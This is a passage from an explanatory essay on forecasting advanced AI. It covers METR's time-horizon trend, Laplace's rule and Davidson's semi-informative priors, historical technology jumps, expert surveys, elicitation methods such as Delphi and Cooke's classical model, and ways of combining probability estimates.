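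Their finding matters more for projections than for the record so far. A working month (167 hours) is over five times as long as METR's longest task, and nobody knows how difficulty rises in that range. A straight line through existing data can't show whether difficulty will level off again, which would bring the 167-hour mark sooner, or rise steeply, which would delay it.

Critics also object that the tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and says the human times came from a small, biased sample of people. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people, shifting goals and results that no program can mark. The news summary reports that software maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, another benchmark. Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems did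 worse on messier tasks of the same length but had been improving at a similar rate on both kinds. If that continues, messiness delays the arrival of useful systems without flattening the trend. But even their messy tasks were far tidier than running a department, and the trend would flatten if messiness hurt performance more on longer jobs.

METR's researchers have been among the more cautious readers of their own chart. One of the paper's main authors wrote in January 2026 that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support (METR, 2026).

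### Could the trend itself change?

An exponential curve fits METR's data better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which speeds up until it becomes vertical. The data cannot rule out an S-curve that eventually levels off, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. METR declines to fit an S-curve because small differences in the early points would produce very different ceilings.

Kwa and colleagues identify several factors that could speed up or slow down the trend. Training AI systems to act over many steps would probably speed it up, as would using AI to do AI research. Slower growth in computing power would slow it down, though better algorithms could make up some of the loss.

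Small changes of pace are hard to notice at first but become important later. A horizon of 12 hours that doubles every 131 days would reach 167 hours in 16 months. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, it would get there in 14 months, and if each took 10 per cent longer, in 19. A planner could easily mistake differences of two or three months for noise. But the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 32 months at a steady pace, 23 in the accelerating case and 44 in the slowing case. A planner can therefore use a short series to project a year or so ahead, but can learn little from it about which of these longer paths AI is on.

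### Laplace's rule of succession

Planners who distrust the trend can ignore AI's measured abilities and instead count the years in which nobody has built AGI. Laplace's rule of succession turns that count into a probability that someone will build it in the next year.

Let p be the unknown chance that one year of research produces AGI, and assume it is the same every year. Laplace gave every value of p between 0 and 1 equal weight at the start. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The average of this over all values of p is the integral of (1 − p)^n from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the average chance of n + m failures is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of m more failures after n have already happened, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next m years is whatever remains:

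m/(n + m + 1).

AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years have passed without AGI, so the rule gives a 10/81, or 12 per cent, chance of AGI in the next ten. One could also argue that serious work began in 2012, when an image-recognition system called AlexNet started the present wave of research. That leaves 14 years of failure and gives a chance of 10/25, or 40 per cent. The rule provides no way to choose between the two dates.

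Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows that the rule has a deeper fault, which is that it gives implausibly high odds before any research has taken place. Applied to AI in 1956, it gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 91 per cent in the first ten. The answer also depends on the unit of time. Counting in two-year periods lowers the chance for the first decade to 83 per cent, and counting in months raises it to 99 per cent.

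### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50 per cent with a first-year chance based on the history of other difficult projects. He calls the result a "semi-informative prior", meaning a starting probability that uses general knowledge about such projects but no judgement about how close AI has come. If the first-year chance is 1/N and n years have failed, then in the simplest version of his model the chance of success within m more years is

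m/(N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case in which N is 2. Davidson prefers an N of about 300, and with that value the start date makes little difference. The chance over the ten years from 2026 is 2.6 per cent counting from 1956 and 3.1 per cent counting from 2012. The gap between 12 and 40 per cent came mostly from the implausibly high chance that Laplace's rule gives the first year. The estimate then falls with each year of failure.

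The estimate now depends mostly on the first-year chance. Davidson sets it using reference classes, which are sets of past cases treated as similar enough to supply a starting probability. The table shows the results of his simplest model for each of his four classes, counting from 1956 and covering the period from the end of 2020 to the end of 2036.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of its relevance |
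|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 4–12% | Most informative |
| Past technologies that transformed work and society | below 1 in 130 | below 8% | Somewhat informative |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1 in 100 | below 9% | Weakly informative |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | about 6% | Least informative |

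Researchers have the best data on how long notable conjectures stayed unsolved, but this class resembles AI least, since proving a theorem has little in common with building a general-purpose machine. Davidson's favourite class has only 11 examples, all of them successes, so he has to adjust for unlisted failures. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

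It may also be better to count growth in research effort or computing power than calendar years. If each fixed percentage increase in either is a separate attempt to build AGI, recent years contain many more attempts than the 1960s did. In Davidson's central case, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4 per cent to 8 per cent for research effort and 15 per cent for computing power. He averages the versions, gives some weight to the possibility that AGI cannot be built at all, and arrives at 8 per cent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent. Under his demanding definition, an AGI must do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

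A comment attached to *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* argues that the model is useless because AI research has no clear "first trial". Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to describe a spread of beliefs about how much effort AGI will need, and that other descriptions give similar results. That seems a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it doesn't make any particular first-year chance more credible.

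A larger limitation is that the model deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the day were so far from AGI. By 2026 the omitted evidence arguably suggested that they were too low. A planner can add this evidence with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence would be if AGI were coming by 2036 than if it weren't. If recent progress is five times as likely if AGI is coming by then, 8 per cent becomes 30 per cent. If it is twenty times as likely, 8 per cent becomes 63 per cent. The precedents can't establish whether five or twenty is right, so people who agree on the starting probability can still reach very different estimates.

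The model is more useful for testing the common argument that AGI is unlikely soon because seventy years have passed without it. In Davidson's framework, a probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5 per cent comes mainly from having believed at the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, because the failures alone don't lower the estimate that far.

### How often does technology jump?

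Planners who rely on a trend also need to know how often trends break. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for past inventions that each put a technology far ahead of its previous trend. It measured each jump by how many years the old trend would have taken to make the same progress. For example, explosives became about four times as powerful per unit of weight over roughly a thousand years, and then nuclear weapons made them more than two thousand times as powerful in 1945.

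Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that ten events across 38 trends clearly produced more than a century's progress at once. They included the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and a new kind of superconductor. On average, a trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of such a jump each year, or about 1 per cent over a decade. This rate is probably too high for technology in general because, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers began by collecting suspected cases of sudden progress, so smooth trends were less likely to be included.

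The way some of the jumps happened is more instructive than the base rate. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they could not fly far enough. When their range reached the width of the ocean in 1919, the record speed rose about fourfold in a single flight. Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted a similar jump when missiles gained intercontinental range.

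AI could produce jumps in the same way, even if its abilities improve smoothly. Consider an insurance claim that needs 20 steps, all of which must be right. A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes 36 per cent of claims correctly, too few to be worth using. At 99 per cent per step, it completes 82 per cent. An insurer that watched only how many staff rival firms had replaced might see almost nothing for years and then a rapid change. Tracking errors per step would have given it some warning.

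Fifteen of the 38 trends also had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump would give planners reason to question their growth rate as well as their starting point. The two AI trends in the study offer little support for expecting a jump, since chess programs improved smoothly and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of its trend.

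### Will AI spread as slowly as electricity did?

Precedents for technology adoption mostly suggest a long wait. Electricity took decades to raise manufacturers' productivity, largely because they had to redesign their factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor and builders could lay out a factory to suit the flow of work. Computers followed a similar course. American firms bought them in large numbers in the 1970s and 1980s, but national productivity growth did not pick up strongly until the mid-1990s. In both cases, buying the equipment was easier than redesigning jobs, retraining people and writing off older investments, which firms had to do before the equipment paid off.

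Economists call electricity and computers general-purpose technologies, and whether AI is one too depends on what people mean by it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found that some writers used "transformative AI" for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for something more drastic. Electricity is a reasonable guide to the first kind of change, but assuming that it also fits the second would presuppose that AI will resemble earlier general-purpose technologies.

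The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with electric motors is that AI may speed up its own development. Electric motors did little to help engineers invent better motors. An AI system that writes code, runs experiments and finds mistakes can help its developer build the next system, which may then do those jobs better. The developer can use each system before anyone else adopts it, so this loop needs no approval from hospitals or courts and no new facilities beyond the data centres.

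The strength of the loop depends on the work that AI does not speed up. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job still takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of the original time, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. If AI speeds up 90 per cent of the work by the same factor, research goes 5.3 times as fast, and the remaining tenth takes up more than half of researchers' time. Sceptics expect experiments that need scarce computing power to limit progress in this way, whereas those who expect rapid acceleration think better systems will find ways to run fewer experiments or ones that need less computing power.

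One case in the AI Impacts study shows the risk of extending an accelerating curve too confidently. The size of British warships had been growing roughly along a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it, was launched in the decade before that date and lost money for years. Demand and repair docks had not kept up with shipbuilders' ambitions, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

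The history of electricity and computers is better evidence about how fast ordinary organisations will change their work than about how fast laboratories will improve their AI systems.

### Using the numbers without choosing a date

A planner can see which assumptions deserve attention by changing them one at a time. The table starts with a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and a doubling time of 131 days, then shows how each change affects the wait for a working-month horizon. The second row assumes that the 12-hour estimate has the same relative error as the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

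| Assumption | Months to a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 16 |
| True starting horizon of 27 hours, or of 6.4 hours | 11, or 20 |
| Doubling time of 89 days, or of 207 days | 11, or 26 |
| 80 per cent success required instead of 50 | 26 |
| A field of work in which AI horizons are ten times shorter | 31 |

Reliability and the kind of work matter as much as the speed of progress, though public debate is mostly about speed. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. A bank that needs its software to be right four times out of five on work unlike programming should measure how well AI does that work before paying for a better forecast of the general trend.

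The figures also give a planner a rough earliest date by which to be ready, but no latest date, since the trend could stall. Suppose a regulator decides in October 2026 to recruit and train people who can test systems with a one-month (167-hour) horizon in software, and that this takes 18 months. The team will be ready in April 2028. Systems would reach that horizon in the same month at the slowest of METR's doubling times, and six to fifteen months earlier at the faster ones. The regulator does not know which rate will hold, or whether any of them will, but if it waits another year, the team will be ready in time only if progress is slower than all of these rates.

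## How far can expert judgement be trusted when it is most of the evidence?

A regulator that cannot tell which of METR's growth rates will hold can ask experts. Their forecasts for advanced AI range from around 2030 into the next century. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement, but a surprising amount comes from whom researchers ask and how they word the question.

### When do experts expect advanced AI?

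The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading venues. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers implied a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2047. In the next round the date was 2042, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts ran that round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, so the newest large survey records opinions that are almost two years old.

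In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80 per cent likely. Multiplying that 80 per cent by the 50 per cent chance of arrival by the median date gives a rough 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so the panel's even-chance date would be later without the condition.

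Individual forecasters and public platforms tend to give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They also say that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

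Kokotajlo's change is probably smaller than it looks. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025), their scenario of very rapid progress, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 13 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 11 per cent in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50 per cent.

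Another of the scenario's authors, the writer Scott Alexander, gives his own dates in *My AI Opinions*. The table sets them beside the others.

| Forecast | Who answered | What has to happen | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers (1,714 answered this question) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, late 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the analysis) | The same | 2042 |
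| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Panel of AI experts | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | Public forecasters | AI meets the site's own checkable criteria, which are easier than most definitions | about 2033 |
| Scott Alexander | One writer | AI can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
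| Daniel Kokotajlo, late 2025 | One forecaster | AGI; his group's model sets the bar at the best human professionals | about 2030 |

Definitions explain only part of the pattern. Metaculus has an easy target and an early date, but Kokotajlo gives the earliest date even though his group uses one of the hardest targets.

Some researchers think AGI already exists, if it is defined loosely enough. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22 per cent said that AGI exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll asked about systems that handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. It was a small online poll, so the percentage deserves little weight.

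### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts tested its own wording by giving different versions of its questions to randomly chosen groups. Half of the 2023 respondents named the years by which they thought machine intelligence had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50 per cent date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. If they had used only one, their headline date would have been about 2040 or about 2057, depending on the format.

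There was a larger gap between the answers about occupations and those about tasks. "Full automation of labour" meant that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave this an even chance by 2116, nearly seventy years after the date for all tasks. In the 2024 round, the dates were 2098 for occupations and 2042 for tasks. Since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, the two questions should have had similar answers.

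Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This conflicts with the survey's wording, since both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", though some respondents may have thought of adoption anyway. Grace and colleagues point out that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and that the question about occupations came after others on truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may make full automation seem further away.

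Answers to questions about catastrophe were inconsistent. One group of respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their estimates were higher, with a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 19.4 per cent, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome and so cannot be more likely than all of them together.

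Members of the general public can be far less consistent. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question format, and were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, which may protect them from errors of that size, though nobody has shown this.

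### Who gets asked?

The choice of experts can affect a forecast as much as a decade of progress in AI. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report that experts saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. That looks close to the latest AI Impacts result, although they surveyed people in 2012 and 2013, long before ChatGPT. Their sample was unusual, however. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of their 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, a specialised field whose members work on building it, and only 29 came from the hundred most-cited AI authors.

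AI Impacts invited a broader group to its first survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports answers from 352 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of those invited. They gave machines an even chance of exceeding human performance by 2061. This was a harder target than Müller and Bostrom's, which required only that machines could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person.

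Later samples also have weaknesses. In 2023, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a change in the mix of countries could change the headline result. Only 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted for the 2024 round replied. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. The survey may therefore have missed many of the people who have seen the newest systems.

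### Have the experts been right before?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. As Sarma and colleagues recount, the experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and those in earlier, failed predictions. Forecasters also tended to predict that it was about 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing. Most of these predictions were informal remarks by people who chose to offer them, and surveys have a more mixed record. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a survey from the early 1970s in which most respondents expected to wait 50 years or more.

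Recent surveys have not put AI a constant number of years away either. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date by which respondents gave AI an even chance of arriving was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in late 2024. The date moved earlier three times running, which suggests a different mistake, because forecasters who make full use of the evidence should not be able to guess which way their next revision will go. The evidence for this mistake is thin, since the first move was only a year and each round had different respondents. When another team resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019, their date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the change was not statistically significant.

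Short-range forecasts offer a fairer test because they can soon be checked against results. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned practised forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. They expected the best system to get about 13 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, by mid-2022. It got 50 per cent, roughly what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57 per cent and the result was 68. But progress was slower than they had predicted on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand doctored pictures.

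The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar problem in 2026. It said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

### Does short-range skill carry over?

Whether that error justifies moving the panel's 2050 date earlier depends on why the experts chose a late date. An expert who extrapolated from benchmarks and underestimated how fast scores would rise should now expect AGI sooner. But an expert who thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes a worker useful can accept every surprising score and keep the same date.

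The 2023 survey suggests that respondents didn't base their long-range forecast for machine intelligence on their short-range forecasts for specific tasks. For the 32 tasks also included in the 2022 survey, the expected dates became earlier by an average of one year, though 11 moved later. The expected date for machine intelligence became earlier by 13 years.

The outcome of a single long-range question is also weak evidence of who forecasts well. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036 and another gives it 40 per cent. If it hasn't arrived by then, the first expert will have given a probability of 0.9 to what happened and the second 0.6. After a ten-year wait, that favours the first by only 1.5 to 1. Twenty such questions, if they were independent, could favour one forecaster by thousands to one. The survey's task questions will eventually provide something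 closer to this, since respondents expected all but four of the 39 tasks to become feasible within ten years.

Superforecasters have the best records on short-range forecasts. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they and subject experts continued to disagree, and no evidence yet shows which group's long-range forecasts deserve more trust.

### How to ask a group of experts

Elicitation is a set procedure for drawing estimates from experts. Structured methods give experts a chance to correct misunderstandings, unlike an ordinary survey, which takes each person's answer only once.

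In a Delphi study, experts answer privately and give reasons. The organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, let the experts revise, and report the final answers after two or more rounds. Anonymity stops a famous professor from swaying the group, and seeing the reasons can reveal that people understood the question differently. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Most such experiments use questions with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence of how accurate Delphi is for forecasts decades ahead.

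The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a group discussion. Each expert first researches the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a level of confidence that the truth lies in that range. The group then sees everyone's answers and discusses them with a facilitator, who encourages people to clarify terms and share evidence without pressing them to agree. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

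Before averaging, the facilitator converts the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess for a milestone is 2040, with a range of 2034 to 2050 and 50 per cent confidence. To get an 80 per cent range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/50, which gives roughly 2030 to 2056. In 2018 Victoria Hemming and colleagues reported a test in which 76 people predicted 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and the second estimates, made after discussion, were better than the first. A similar discussion might also have shown AI Impacts why its respondents expected occupations to be automated so much later than tasks.

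Both methods normally count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model weights them by performance. The analyst mixes in test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each question, the expert gives three values: a low value that has a 5 per cent chance of being too high, a middle value that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high value that has a 5 per cent chance of being too low. If the expert is well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match how often things happen, about 5 per cent of true answers will fall below the low value, 45 per cent between the low and middle values, 45 per cent between the middle and high values, and 5 per cent above the high value.

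Let N be the number of test questions, pᵢ these expected shares and sᵢ the shares that actually occur. The analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the calibration score. With 20 questions, an expert with one answer below the range, nine in each middle band and one above scores 1. An expert whose ranges miss six answers, three on each side, and who has seven in each middle band, scores about 0.10. If the ranges miss ten answers, five on each side, the score is about 0.0001. The analyst multiplies this by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, and drops experts whose calibration is below a cut-off. The products then serve as weights for averaging the experts' answers to the real questions.

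Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 past studies, setting aside some test questions to check the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a combined measure of calibration and information. Most of the gain came from narrower ranges, and equal weights were better calibrated on the questions set aside. Cooke had developed the method himself, and Robert Clemen had found little advantage for it in an earlier check of this kind.

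Good test questions about advanced AI are hard to write. An analyst could ask for next quarter's benchmark scores or the share of firms that will report using AI in the next official survey, but people inside the laboratories may already know the scores, and neither answer reveals much about how AI will behave once it does most research. Errors on the questions are also correlated. If progress speeds up unexpectedly, an expert may miss twenty benchmark questions for the same reason, and the score will count that one mistake twenty times. During a boom, the method could give nearly all the weight to whoever had made the boldest extrapolations, and that person might be the worst guide to a slowdown.

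### What 272 experts said about AI risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each of the 24 kinds of risk received between 34 and 163 answers. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and again assuming that both would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Between rounds, they saw anonymous comments and charts of everyone's ratings.

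| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Without extra precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap and a single event could count under several headings. An AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon, for example, fits both of the first two rows.

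The word "catastrophe" also covers both more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in financial losses. American regulators value a saved life at roughly $10 million or more, so a million deaths would be roughly a hundred times as costly as the financial threshold. Some experts may have been picturing a very expensive cyber attack. Forecasting tournaments that counted only far deadlier events, in one case 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

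The panel agreed more about who is vulnerable. Consensus required at least 90 per cent of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60 per cent to be exactly on it. The panel reached consensus in 81 per cent of cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The researchers set no consensus test for the probability of catastrophe, and experts' estimates of it differed sharply.

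The study is more useful for ranking risks than for putting a number on any of them. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters do. In the later rounds, participants also saw their previous answers already filled in, which saved time but made it easier to keep an answer than to change it.

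### Turning several estimates into one

Suppose three experts put the chance of a serious AI incident within five years at 1, 10 and 60 per cent. A planner can combine these estimates in several reasonable ways.

The mean is 24 per cent. Using it makes sense if the planner thinks that one of the experts has the right picture of the world and that each is equally likely to be the one. The median is 10 per cent. Using it limits the influence of someone who misread the question or exaggerated for effect, but it doesn't reflect how worried the worried expert is. If the third estimate rose from 60 to 95 per cent, the mean would rise to 35 and the median would stay at 10.

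The third method uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three experts' odds are 0.0101, 0.111 and 1.5. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives 0.119, which converts back to a probability of about 11 per cent. This "geometric mean of odds" suits cases where the experts estimate the same thing from similar evidence, and where their errors are as likely to multiply the odds by a given factor as to divide them by it.

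The geometric mean also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose a test result doubles everyone's odds. The geometric mean rises to 19 per cent whether the planner updates each expert's estimate before combining them or updates the combined figure. The ordinary mean gives 32 per cent if the planner updates the estimates first and 38 per cent if the planner combines them first. The weakness of the geometric mean is that one very confident sceptic can dominate it. If the lowest estimate fell from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the geometric mean would drop from 11 per cent to 2.5 per cent, while the ordinary mean would barely change.

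The choice of method can settle a decision. A safeguard that costs £5 million and would prevent a £40 million loss is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 12.5 per cent. Here it is worth buying only if we use the mean, not either of the other two methods. AI Impacts' headline dates depend on a similar choice. Its researchers fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent, so 2047 is not the middle respondent's date. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the survey's general question about extinction or loss of power doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent, so a reporter could fairly write that researchers' fear had doubled or that it had hardly changed.

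Whichever method the planner uses, a single number doesn't show why the experts disagree. If the expert who estimated 60 per cent knows of a weakness in a particular power grid's software, the planner should check the software before averaging the estimates.

### What are they disagreeing about?

Sarma and colleagues trace most of the spread in AI forecasts to disputes over capability, diffusion and the speed of take-off. These disputes rest on judgements about how the world works, so better elicitation can clarify them but can't settle them.

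The capability dispute is about whether larger versions of current systems can reach AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 52 per cent of researchers thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19 per cent thought current methods were enough and 26 per cent thought they might be. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is needed could still expect AGI soon if they think today's systems can help to find it. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger sceptical view, that these systems lack the creativity to invent their own replacements. They suggest watching whether systems that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle problems unlike anything in their training data.

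Alexander's forecast is easier to use because he separately estimates diffusion, the spread of a capability through the economy. He gives an even chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Adding ten years to his 2034 date suggests the mid-2040s, though medians don't add exactly. An employment ministry could accept his view of the technology but double the gap and plan for the mid-2050s.

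"Take-off" refers to how fast AI improves after it reaches human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it by the time from human-level to far superhuman AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measures it by economic growth, and calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Even that would be faster than the world economy has ever grown, so two people who both predict a "slow take-off" may have very different futures in mind.

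Forecasts of take-off also differ by profession. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18 per cent for a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Much of the gap may therefore come from different expectations about whether AI will reach that level, and evaluators can test whether it has.

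AI researchers have hardly changed their minds about take-off. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, their median estimate of the chance of explosive technological progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence was 20 per cent. Over the same period, they brought forward their forecast for the arrival of such intelligence by 14 years, so whatever made them expect it sooner did not raise their estimate of explosive progress afterwards.

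### Interested experts

The people who know most about the newest systems often gain from particular forecasts. A laboratory that predicts AGI within two years may find it easier to raise money and hire staff. Sarma and colleagues treat the industry's huge investments as a sign of sincere belief. They also note that the companies spending the most often make the boldest predictions, and that fear of a rival could justify the same spending. A planner who treats the forecast and the investment as separate evidence may be counting one belief twice.

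Financial interests can also affect the measurements that other experts rely on. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Outside forecasters had to judge that score without knowing who had seen the questions, although OpenAI's access doesn't prove that the score was wrong.

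Even people with no reason to exaggerate can misjudge their own experience. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved since, so the trial is a poor guide to how much AI helps programmers now. It is still a good reason to prefer measured output to researchers' impressions when estimating how much AI speeds up AI research.

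Betting markets reward accuracy with money, but the reward is weak for distant events. Suppose a contract costs 60p in 2026 and pays £1 in 2040 if AGI has arrived by then. A buyer who is certain it will pay out earns about 3.7 per cent a year, roughly what a safe bond might pay. So few people would bother to correct a wrong price, and a rich investor who wanted to shift public expectations could do so fairly cheaply in a market with little trading.

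### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasters are hard to score when their predictions change what people do. Suppose ministers read an expert panel's forecast that dangerous AI capabilities have a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. They impose precautions that cut the chance to 12 per cent, and no catastrophe occurs. That outcome was likely at either figure, so it doesn't show whether the panel was right or whether the precautions worked, though critics will say that the panel exaggerated.

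Forecasts can also make experts' errors more alike. Researchers at different laboratories read the same predictions and often know each other, and Sarma and colleagues warn that shared networks and incentives can produce shared mistakes. If twenty experts all adjusted their dates after reading one influential scenario, a planner who surveys them may mostly learn how persuasive that scenario was. Survey organisers can reduce this influence by collecting private estimates and reasons before any discussion, and by asking each expert which forecasts they relied on.

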